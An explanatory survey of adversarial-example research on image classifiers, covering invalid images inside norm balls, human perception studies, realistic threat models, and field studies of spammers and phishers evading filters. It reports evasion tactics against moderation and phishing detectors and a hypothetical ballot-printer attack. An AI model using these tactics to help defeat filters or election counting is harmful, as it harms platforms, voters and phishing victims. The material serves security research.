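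The team then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP that has a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 program-made images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. A program that always repeated the original label would have scored about the same, since people saw a new digit in 37% of the program-made images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The certificates are valid guarantees that the network's label won't change within the radius, but that label is wrong for many images in which people see a different digit.

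Robust training seems to cause some of this. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same design against ℓ∞ changes of increasing size, and the larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people. Another comparison gives weaker evidence. On the images that people relabelled at radius 0.3, an adversarially trained network never agreed with them, while an undefended one did 33% of the time. But there were only about 21 such images, and the undefended network in the earlier paper never agreed with people either.

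Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST images are centred, straightened and nearly pure black and white. The 7 and the 9 that are so close in ℓ2 norm differ by 0.996 at one pixel, so their ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.4 do not overlap. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the digit in MNIST and survive large changes to the image but do not define the digit, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8. Adding rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

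### How well norms match human judgement

The same amount of change can leave an image easy to recognise or make it unrecognisable. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with 399 participants, who saw one of three kinds of image and picked one of ten labels. Some saw unaltered images. Others saw attacks intended to fool only a network, and the rest saw changes of similar size intended to mislead people as well. The table gives the participants' average accuracy:

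| Data set and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Sharif and colleagues' clearest result is on MNIST, where a team member redrew the digits by hand and participants were confident in their wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, participants' confidence dropped along with their accuracy, so many of those images may have been unclear rather than showing a different object. The CIFAR-10 changes were also large, at more than three times the usual ℓ∞ radius and twelve times the usual ℓ2 radius. The researchers acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool anyone.

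People can notice a change that is too small to make them mislabel the image. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked people to increase a distortion step by step until they could just see it, and analysed the answers of 42 participants. If an ℓp norm matched perception, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. For a photograph of a macaw, the typical just-noticeable change had an ℓ2 length of 1,049 for a PGD attack and 4,402 for a distortion that moved every value towards mid-grey (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255).

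Another comparison rules out every ℓp norm at once. Changing the red values of 288 pixels in a photograph of a cat became noticeable at 62 brightness steps when the pixels were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Any ℓp norm would treat the two changes as equal at the same number of steps. Of the measures that Sen and colleagues tested, the ℓ3 norm came closest to human judgement, ahead of a Wasserstein distance and a distance based on a network's features. (LPIPS, which some defences use in training, did track how visible attacks were in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020).)

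### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Some attacks at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 also change what people see in the image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that ranks first on RobustBench, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those images.

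On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they would also have recognised all the images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. The team predicts by extrapolation that adversarial training would level off near the same figure, even with unlimited computation and perfect training data.

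Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers gave the original label and nobody gave it with high confidence. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. These are the best candidates for a real change of label, and they number roughly 280, almost 3% of the test set. The other invalid images no longer showed any object clearly.

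The attack did not cause all of the 727 mislabellings, since the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before they were altered. But 3% may underestimate how many balls contain an image of another class, because the attack searched for images that fool the network, not people, and the team did not search the balls around the other 7,371 images.

Invalid images make robust networks look less accurate than they are. Excluding them raises the leading network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%. Because of these images, a certified accuracy above about 97% at this radius would include guaranteed mistakes, but the best so far is about 40%.

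*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a CIFAR-100 case in which a change within 8/255 made a house look like a road. People at a lecture, choosing from a short list of labels, said it was a road. The demonstration was informal, but it supports the paper's argument against counting such images as successful attacks.

### Small radii on photographs

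The MNIST radius of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, compared with eight in the usual CIFAR-10 test. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks were robust to such large changes, and they expect the same conflict on other tasks once networks become robust enough. Researchers could avoid the conflict by choosing radii at which labels almost never change, but Tramèr and colleagues point to CIFAR-10 defences designed for 32/255, where a change can turn one class into another.

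On ImageNet photographs, the known changes that alter the correct label are much larger than the certified radii. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22. Smoothing certificates on ImageNet reach radii of about 3. If replacing an object changes each colour value by 0.5, an ℓ2 change of 3 can replace only 12 pixels, while a change of 19 can replace about 480. A certificate at radius 3 could therefore cover the replacement of a tiny object, but few labels depend on only 12 pixels.

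An attack can do more by altering the whole image. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes with an ℓ2 norm of 30, which is about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. People saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers did not match the original animal, and viewing for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Testing only attacks designed with ordinary networks can therefore make a radius seem safer than it is.

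The evidence suggests that the limit for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10 is near 8/255, where a few per cent of labels change. None of these studies reports a changed label at 2/255 or 4/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at spotting attacks at small radii and much better at 8/255. The experiment did not test whether people would change the label, but they are unlikely to do so because of a change they cannot see. No single radius suits every image, however. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were much easier to turn into each other than others.

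A certificate with a small radius does not force a network to make invariance errors, in which its prediction stays the same although the correct label has changed. The network can still make these errors outside the ball. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, MNIST networks trained at a radius of 0.2 made more invariance errors on perturbations of size 0.3 and 0.4 than an undefended network did. Even training at radii below 0.1 had some effect.

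Robust ImageNet networks also place the boundaries between classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a GAN to make 1,008 images on which two networks, both adversarially trained at 4/255, confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because every answer matched exactly one network of the pair. The results for 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images do not lie in a ball around any photograph, so the disagreements are not invariance errors in the strict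 sense.

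## Are small norm-bounded changes a realistic model of an attacker?

Most attackers have no reason to limit themselves to small norm-bounded changes. Gilmer and colleagues made this objection in 2018, after surveying defence papers that claimed to improve security. Well over fifty used nearly the same game, which they call the standard rules: the attacker receives a random test image, may change it only within a small norm ball, and wins if the classifier mislabels the result. Their argument against these rules has five premises:

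1. No known attacker needs a change that people cannot notice.
2. The attacks that defence papers cite as motivation have easier alternatives or do not follow the standard rules.
3. An attacker who receives random images can win without changing any of them, by waiting for an ordinary mistake.
4. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images therefore probably makes a system less secure.
5. Robustness inside the ball does not carry over to other attacks.

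They conclude that work on small changes can contribute to machine learning, but researchers should not call it security research unless they can point to a realistic attacker. Most of the argument has held up, but the premise about ordinary accuracy is too strong, and a 2026 study of election ballots describes an attacker who would need to go unnoticed.

### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by whether they can choose their starting image and by what the result has to look like. This gives five action spaces, and they looked for a real product or service to match each one:

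| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so little that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter; posting compromising pictures of a particular person |
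| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | Hiding a voice-assistant command in an advertisement; getting a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware, objectionable images |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate has to stream one particular match, but the viewers want the stream and will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed television screen. A spammer can write a message from scratch. A group of banned people can send whichever member is easiest to disguise. The voice-assistant scenario is weaker because it requires someone to be listening and the device not to confirm the command aloud. Gilmer and colleagues describe all of these scenarios as sketches, not full analyses.

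In many of the scenarios, a less noticeable change would help the attacker, who could deny it or use it for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can settle for a visible one or start from a different image. Even an attacker who had to stay invisible could go outside the norm ball, for example by shifting the picture by one pixel.

### Stop signs, number plates and cheques

Defence papers often cite altered stop signs as a danger to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work from any angle and in any light. Cars have to cope with such problems anyway, because signs blow down and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. Stickers might go unnoticed for longer than a missing sign, but the stickers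 that fooled classifiers in experiments were not small changes as measured by the usual norms.

Several other examples fail because a person may check the result:

- A driver might alter a number plate so that speed cameras misread it. A misreading could simply lead a person to review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate, or some fake mud, would defeat the reviewer too.
- A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank employee who compares the cheque with the transaction will reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery may work better.
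- An intruder might wear patterned glasses that make face recognition report someone else's identity. A good mask would also fool the guard.

If a person checks the result, fooling only the machine achieves little, and if nobody looks at the input, the attacker has no need to be subtle. Malware is an example of the second case. Some defences assume a limit on how many of a program's measured features the attacker can change, but malware authors can rewrite any amount of code if the program still does its job.

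### Ballots that voters must not notice

Subtlety would matter to an attacker if people saw the input first and a machine later made the decision alone. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, though they do not present it as a reply to Gilmer and colleagues. The attacker takes control of a ballot printer and adds a faint pattern to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name. The goal is for the classifier that counts the ballots to read the bubble as filled without the voter noticing the pattern.

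If the voter left the contest blank, the attacker's candidate gains a vote. If the voter marked the other candidate, the ballot seems to have two marks, and the study assumes that officials discard it. Let p be the share of voters who choose the leading candidate and Δ that candidate's lead. On average, the attacker cancels the lead by altering a fraction

$$\frac{\Delta}{1 + \Delta - p}$$

of the ballots. For a result of 50% to 48%, with 2% left blank, this is 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%. With 100,000 voters, a 95% chance of winning would take about 4.8%, provided that every altered bubble fools the classifier.

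To set the size of the changes, six election-security experts looked at printed examples and voted on which were imperceptible. The limit was 16/255 for ℓ∞ changes and 2 for ℓ2 changes, on bubble images of 40×50 pixels. Kamal and colleagues then attacked four classifiers with six kinds of norm-bounded change, both as image files and after printing and scanning. Across all settings they printed 144,000 altered bubbles. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the most effective attack at the experts' limits:

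| Classifier | Printed, no attack | Attacked, digital | Attacked, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 97.7 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| VGG-16 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 97.1 |
| CaiT, a vision transformer | 99.4 | 49.8 | 50.1 |

Half the bubbles were empty and half were filled, so an accuracy of 50% can mean that the classifier labeled every bubble as filled. Kamal and colleagues report that this pattern was common, and labeling empty bubbles as filled is the error the attacker wants.

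This comes close to the case Gilmer and colleagues could not find. The altered ballot is technically a non-suspicious input, because the voter has no original to compare it with. But the voter can compare the bubbles on the page with each other, and an empty bubble has few places to hide a large change. The threat is still hypothetical, since the team attacked no model used in US elections. A hand count would also expose the attack, because people would see only the voters' marks. A corrupt printer may also have simpler ways to spoil ballots.

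### The test set attack

The test set attack does not alter images. The attacker submits natural images until the classifier gets one wrong, so the attack works against every defence whose test error is above zero. Many defences raise that error. Engstrom and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with 92.6% accuracy to an ℓ∞-trained network with 80.2% accuracy. On average, the standard network makes its first mistake after about 14 random images and the ℓ∞-trained network after about five. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network has an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 41.0%, so the attack needs fewer than two images on average. Certification does not prevent the attack, because the classifier can also certify a wrong label on a natural image.

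Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something similar for fun. Twitter users posted pictures that fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judged whether a picture showed a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users apparently had no special knowledge of machine learning.

The attack is useless to someone who has to get one particular image past a filter, such as the pirate with the boxing match. It also doesn't show that a robust network is worse under the standard rules, because accuracy under attack already counts ordinary mistakes: the attacker can choose to make no change. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius, the leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under attack, so an attacker needs to try about four random images to find one that works. That is a real improvement over an undefended network, which fails on the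 first, but needing four attempts will hardly stop an attacker unless the system limits retries.

### Does lower accuracy mean lower security?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a separate subsection, where he argues that this volume is usually irrelevant. For a given step size, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each image, so its outputs together have zero volume. Yet any attacker can compute them, and most undefended classifiers get them wrong with very high probability. Goodfellow thinks security depends on how easy errors are to find, whether they can be repeated and whether other models share them. In his 2018 lecture, he added that a mistake is less dangerous if the model makes it with low confidence or if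 the attacker gains little from it.

Goodfellow would choose a model by estimating how often it will face attacks. If a fraction a of inputs are attacks, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,A_{\mathrm{clean}} + a\,A_{\mathrm{attack}}$$

In his ImageNet example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing beats an undefended network once attacks make up more than 7.1% of the inputs. For current CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the same calculation puts the threshold at 1.5% for the leading robust network on RobustBench, because it is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the undefended one. The threshold rises to 51% for the best-tuned MTL-IBP network, which gives up far more clean accuracy for its certificates.

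These break-even points assume that all errors cost the same and that attackers stay inside the ball. Goodfellow also notes that a more vulnerable model may attract more attacks. Still, the calculation shows that a loss of ordinary accuracy does not always make a system less secure. That loss is now small for the best adversarially trained network, but it remains a serious concern for networks with deterministic certificates at this radius.

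### Digits with altered backgrounds

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over beyond the norm bound by attacking the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken at the ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 it was designed for. Their attack could change an image in any way that left the original digit clearly visible.

One attack changed the background by any amount but left alone every pixel brighter than 0.7 and any pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one that bright. It reduced accuracy to 0%. The other attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still answered correctly. It used no information about the network and took a median of six attempts.

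Enlarging the ball would not have defended against the background changes, because a ball large enough to contain them would also contain other digits. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the network was never meant to resist such changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not break the defence, although it may show that the defence has limited practical use.

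Norm-ball training sometimes helps against other kinds of attack. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, ℓ∞ training helped a great deal against recolouring but hardly at all against their combined attack. A defender therefore cannot assume that norm-ball robustness will protect against a different kind of change.

### The norm ball as a practice problem

Some of the strongest arguments for the standard norm-bounded threat model do not claim that it is realistic. Goodfellow values the norm ball because inputs inside it can automatically be given the original input's label, and he says it is a misconception that the changes were meant to be imperceptible. The ball should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, so that the test covers more of the input space.

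He compares the norm ball to the fruit fly in biology, a convenient subject for basic research. He had hoped that some simple method would do well both inside the ball and on images that are harder to label. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best methods, including certified ones, directly optimised the score inside the ball and didn't generalise beyond it. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that the game is popular because one short equation defines it and people can play it without knowing about any application.

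The 2019 guide, whose authors include Goodfellow and Mądry, gives two reasons to study attacks even when there is no real attacker. Attacks can measure how far machines still are from human abilities, and they can find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. This is a good reason to look for worst cases, but not to limit the search to a norm ball.

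Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness within the norm ball is a minimum requirement. They call the threat model "highly limited", but say that a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The argument is sound when attackers control the pixels directly, since anyone who can upload any image can upload a slightly altered one. It is less certain when the attack has to pass through a printer or a camera. For example, the ResNet-20 ballot classifier misclassified every digitally altered bubble under three of the attacks, but classified at least 97.1% of the printed versions correctly. A second network that cleaned up the scans may have helped, and an attack designed to survive printing might do better.

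### Errors in random noise

Gilmer returned to the subject in 2019 with a different argument for looking beyond small changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, link adversarial examples to the ordinary mistakes that classifiers make on noisy images. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error lies at a distance of

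$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

This has the same form as the radius in randomized smoothing, because the worst case in that proof also has a flat boundary. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, so a 1% error rate on noisy copies implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original.

For most test images, the nearest error that PGD found was close to the distance predicted from the error rate in noise, even though the boundaries of neural networks are not flat. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, PGD found an error at 0.024. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further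 away than predicted.

A theorem about Gaussian distributions limits how far any classifier's errors can be from typical copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. For a given σ, a classifier can raise this limit only by making fewer mistakes on the noisy copies. The limit applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image at the centre.

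These results suggest that small adversarial changes are more one symptom of imperfect accuracy than a special security hole. The conference version, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019), proposes testing a defence by measuring its error rate on noisy images. This requires only random sampling, so a failed search for attacks cannot make the defence look better than it is. The 2018 paper had already recommended similar tests with random transformations, some held back during training. Passing such a test would not protect against an attacker who searches for rare failures, but an attacker who only adds random noise will eventually find failures if they are common enough.

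### Certificates and "security theater"

Certificates remove the risk that a defense looks robust only because it was tested against weak attacks, but they still cover only changes within the norm ball. Cullen and colleagues warn in a 2025 position paper that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", because the word "guarantee" implies more than the proof establishes. Someone who believes that a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection.

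Cullen and colleagues accept in principle the reply that any guarantee improves security, even an incomplete one, but answer that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit by drawing attention away from other defences and from further improvements to the model. A second reply is that certificates are still a research subject for technical users. They answer that those users also need to know the limits, and that other people will rely on what those users say.

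Both answers are predictions about how people will behave. The paper gives no example of an organisation that dropped another protection because it had certificates, so the warning is plausible but untested. It also doesn't count against certificates whose norm and radius are clearly stated. Cullen and colleagues suggest combining certificates with other screening and human judgement. They are less careful when they call the size of a norm ball a "reliable proxy" for how easily people can detect an attack, because the 2018 paper they cite for this says that ℓp norms are a poor measure of what people see.

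*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) defends certifying each incoming input and abstaining when certification fails, but argues that running the network thousands of times per input is wasteful when most inputs are clean.

They instead use a faster test, which they calibrate on a sample of clean images. It guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share of inputs will pass the test after an attack has changed their label. They set this share at 5% for ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.14. Certification then takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, although choosing the label still takes another 50. The faster test passes 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing.

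The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The 5% is an average over starting images that resemble the calibration sample, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say that it does not hold for any particular input. An attacker who can choose the starting image could therefore pick ones on which the test fails most often. An ordinary smoothing certificate limits the chance of error for each input separately. The new guarantee depends on two of the standard rules, the small ball and the random starting image, while an ordinary certificate that the label stays constant depends only on the ball.

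### Newer problems are harder to measure

Since 2018, much of the field has moved on to attackers who face no norm limit, mainly people who try to misuse language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this has made progress harder to recognise. The norm-bounded threat model specifies what the attacker may do, and a program can check whether the label changed. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers tried to block. Neither the attacker's limits nor success is precisely defined for jailbreaks, because any text can be a prompt and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which may itself be wrong or open to attack.

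Strong attacks are also harder to find automatically for language models than for image models, where gradient methods find worse cases than people do. Attacks written by people still often beat automatic ones on language models, so a defender has no reliable way to generate the strongest attacks for testing or training.

Rando and colleagues respond to the view that the difficulty is healthy because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They consider realistic problems worth studying when the potential harm is clear, but argue that scientific understanding advances better on small, well-defined problems. If researchers cannot solve those, they argue, there is little hope of solving broader ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise describes the main purpose of robustness research as long-term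 insight rather than the immediate protection of real systems.

This is a good argument for having some well-defined problem, but a weaker one for choosing the norm ball. Goodfellow hoped that solutions would carry over, but they mostly haven't, and a decade of clear measurements inside the ball provides little information about what happens outside it. Rotations within a fixed range of angles are just as easy to define, and a program can check the label there too. Rando and colleagues also ask authors to state whether a paper is meant to secure a real system or to advance understanding, a request similar to one Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018.

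## What do people who attack deployed classifiers do?

In documented cases, people who attack deployed image classifiers mostly make crude, visible changes, such as blurring a picture, covering part of it or removing a logo. Field studies of pornographic advertising and phishing found no attack that clearly used gradients or a change too small to notice. This supports the 2018 argument by Gilmer and colleagues, which relied mostly on hypothetical scenarios. However, the field studies could easily miss the most sophisticated attacks.

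### Pornographic advertisements

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang et al., 2019) studied altered pornographic images on two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both ban pornography, but spammers post it to advertise sex apps, gambling sites and other illicit products. The images have to get past automatic filters and still attract viewers.

The team collected 4.04 million images between March and August 2018 and built a detector to search them. It looks for text or a QR code, finds the people in the picture and checks each of them for explicit content, so that noise elsewhere matters less. It then runs four widely used filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps only images that at least one of them misses. This left 4,353 images. (On a labelled test set, 91% of the detector's finds were correct, and it found 85% of the altered advertisements.)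 The spammers had used seven kinds of change, often several at once:

| Change | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Colour change | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

All four filters missed 35.6% of the images. That figure overstates how often they failed, because the team had already discarded every image that all four caught.

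These changes lie far outside the usual norm balls. When Yuan and colleagues imitated the spammers' methods on other pornographic images, their weakest noise had a standard deviation of about 0.29. On a 224×224 colour photograph, that is an ℓ2 change of about 112 before clipping, roughly 30 times the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 votes. Training on noisy images might help, since training for smoothing at σ = 0.5 uses stronger noise, but the network's certificates would not cover the change. Rotating the images by 45° hid them from Google's and Yahoo's filters much better than rotating them by 90° or 180°. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the filters' training images included only right-angle rotations.

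The team also looked for images that seemed almost unaltered and got past all four filters, but found none. To check that their detector could catch such images, they made 200 of them with Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack on Yahoo's filter. The detector caught 196, while Yahoo's filter missed all 200. This supports the finding, though the check covers only one attack on one filter. The study also covered only two platforms in one country over a few months. In a smaller search of Twitter, the team found six altered advertisements among 80,000 images, and they attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship.

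Moderation services have changed since 2018, but *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image transformations can still defeat them. It tested OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's services from the outside. An audit by researchers is evidence of what would work, not of what attackers are doing.

### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords. Some detectors compare a page's screenshot and logos with the genuine ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined one commercial detector's logs from July 2022 for the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. Out of hundreds of thousands of pages, the detector had sent 9,174 to human analysts because its classifications were uncertain. Two members of the team went through 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 possible adversarial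 examples. The other 4,500 were merely unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages used these tactics, some of them in combination:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images on one page | 10 |
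| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of the tricks requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how a phishing page was made without asking the attacker.

The larger problem is that the sample leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely. Such a page would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached an analyst, and a good gradient attack would be designed to get that score. The study is therefore strong evidence that crude tricks are common but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

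In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from phishing reports instead of pages that one detector was uncertain about. They ran detectors from the research literature on up to 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and reviewed 6,000 that the detectors had missed. Of the 4,000 pages missed by four logo-based detectors, 60% differed visibly from the genuine site. Some had no logo, some had extra text, and many had an outdated logo. Not all of these differences were tricks, since a phisher may have copied an old page. Adding newer logos to the reference list of one detector, Phishpedia, raised its detection rate on known brands from 74% to 88%. The phishers were probably not trying to evade these particular detectors.

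On the other 40%, the logo looked like the genuine one. Ji and colleagues suggest that some of these may be adversarial changes, because many scored only a little below the detection threshold. The evidence for this is thin. They compared 934 of the logos with genuine ones using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1, and 93% scored below 0.7. Small norm-bounded changes would normally leave the score much higher. (The team had to choose which genuine logo to compare each one with, so some low scores may come from a poor match.)

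Their laboratory tests help to explain why phishers might not bother with gradients. They altered logos on the websites of 110 brands, paired the pages with look-alike web addresses, and measured how many the detectors caught:

| Change to the logo | Caught by Phishpedia | Caught by PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| PGD perturbation | 58% | 20% |
| Blurring | 32% | 9% |
| New colours | 18% | 12% |
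| Removal | 11% | 1% |

Removing the logo worked far better than perturbing it. Ji and colleagues seem to have tested the same perturbed logos on every detector, so perturbations tuned to a single detector might do better. But phishers can rarely tune an attack to a detector they cannot see.

Phishers can also keep the classifier from receiving an image of the page, which makes its robustness irrelevant. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that recipients then reported. To study the messages, the team had to build software that overcomes cloaking, in which a website hides its real content from automated visitors.

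### The starting image and the audience

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random test image. The spammers on Tieba and Weibo chose their own images and often reused them. Of the 4,353 advertisements, 3,981 shared explicit content with at least one other advertisement. The largest campaign had 1,325 images, and 1,238 of them were variants of a single picture. Certified accuracy is an average over random test images, so it is a poor guide to this kind of attack, where the spammer needs only one picture that is easy to disguise and can then post many versions of it.

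Viewers of these advertisements tolerate noise and stickers, whereas a phishing victim must believe the page is genuine. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector in late 2022, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, and others were easy to recognise. Phishers therefore benefit from subtlety. But the victim, like the voter with an altered ballot, has no original for comparison, and so may not notice a restyled company name even though it is a large change in any ℓp norm.

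People who want to hide from face recognition may have the aims closest to those in the standard threat model. They start from a particular photograph of their own and want it to remain worth sharing. *AuraMask* (2026) notes that an imperceptible change would intuitively suit them, but the tool it presents develops filters that are meant to look attractive, which is another way to make a visible change acceptable.

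### What attackers can see and try

Most attackers know much less about the classifier than white-box research assumes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, mostly in Europe and North America, and asked what outsiders could access in one of their projects:

- In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model itself, which is what a white-box attack requires.
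- Without the requirement to have the model, the share rose to 34.6%.
- In 25.1% of cases, outsiders had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

The survey also asked how many inputs an outsider could submit. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed that many. They conclude that research is too generous to the attacker. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 attempts also works where there is no limit. By the survey's figures, such an attack would be possible in about 24% of projects, and one that needed a handful of attempts in about 44%.

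These percentages describe access rather than attacks, and they cover all kinds of AI. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 values, far fewer than a photograph has. The 4.1% may understate what attackers can find out, because 48.1% of respondents said they adapted models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker could run a gradient attack on it and hope that the result transfers to the adapted one.

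Large platforms make it even harder for attackers to experiment. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for abnormal behaviour. Only the fourth, which includes the image classifiers, examines the content. A program that submits thousands of slightly different images is likely to trip the first layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same image may get different responses at different times. By contrast, an attacker in a typical black-box experiment sees the classifier's output every time.

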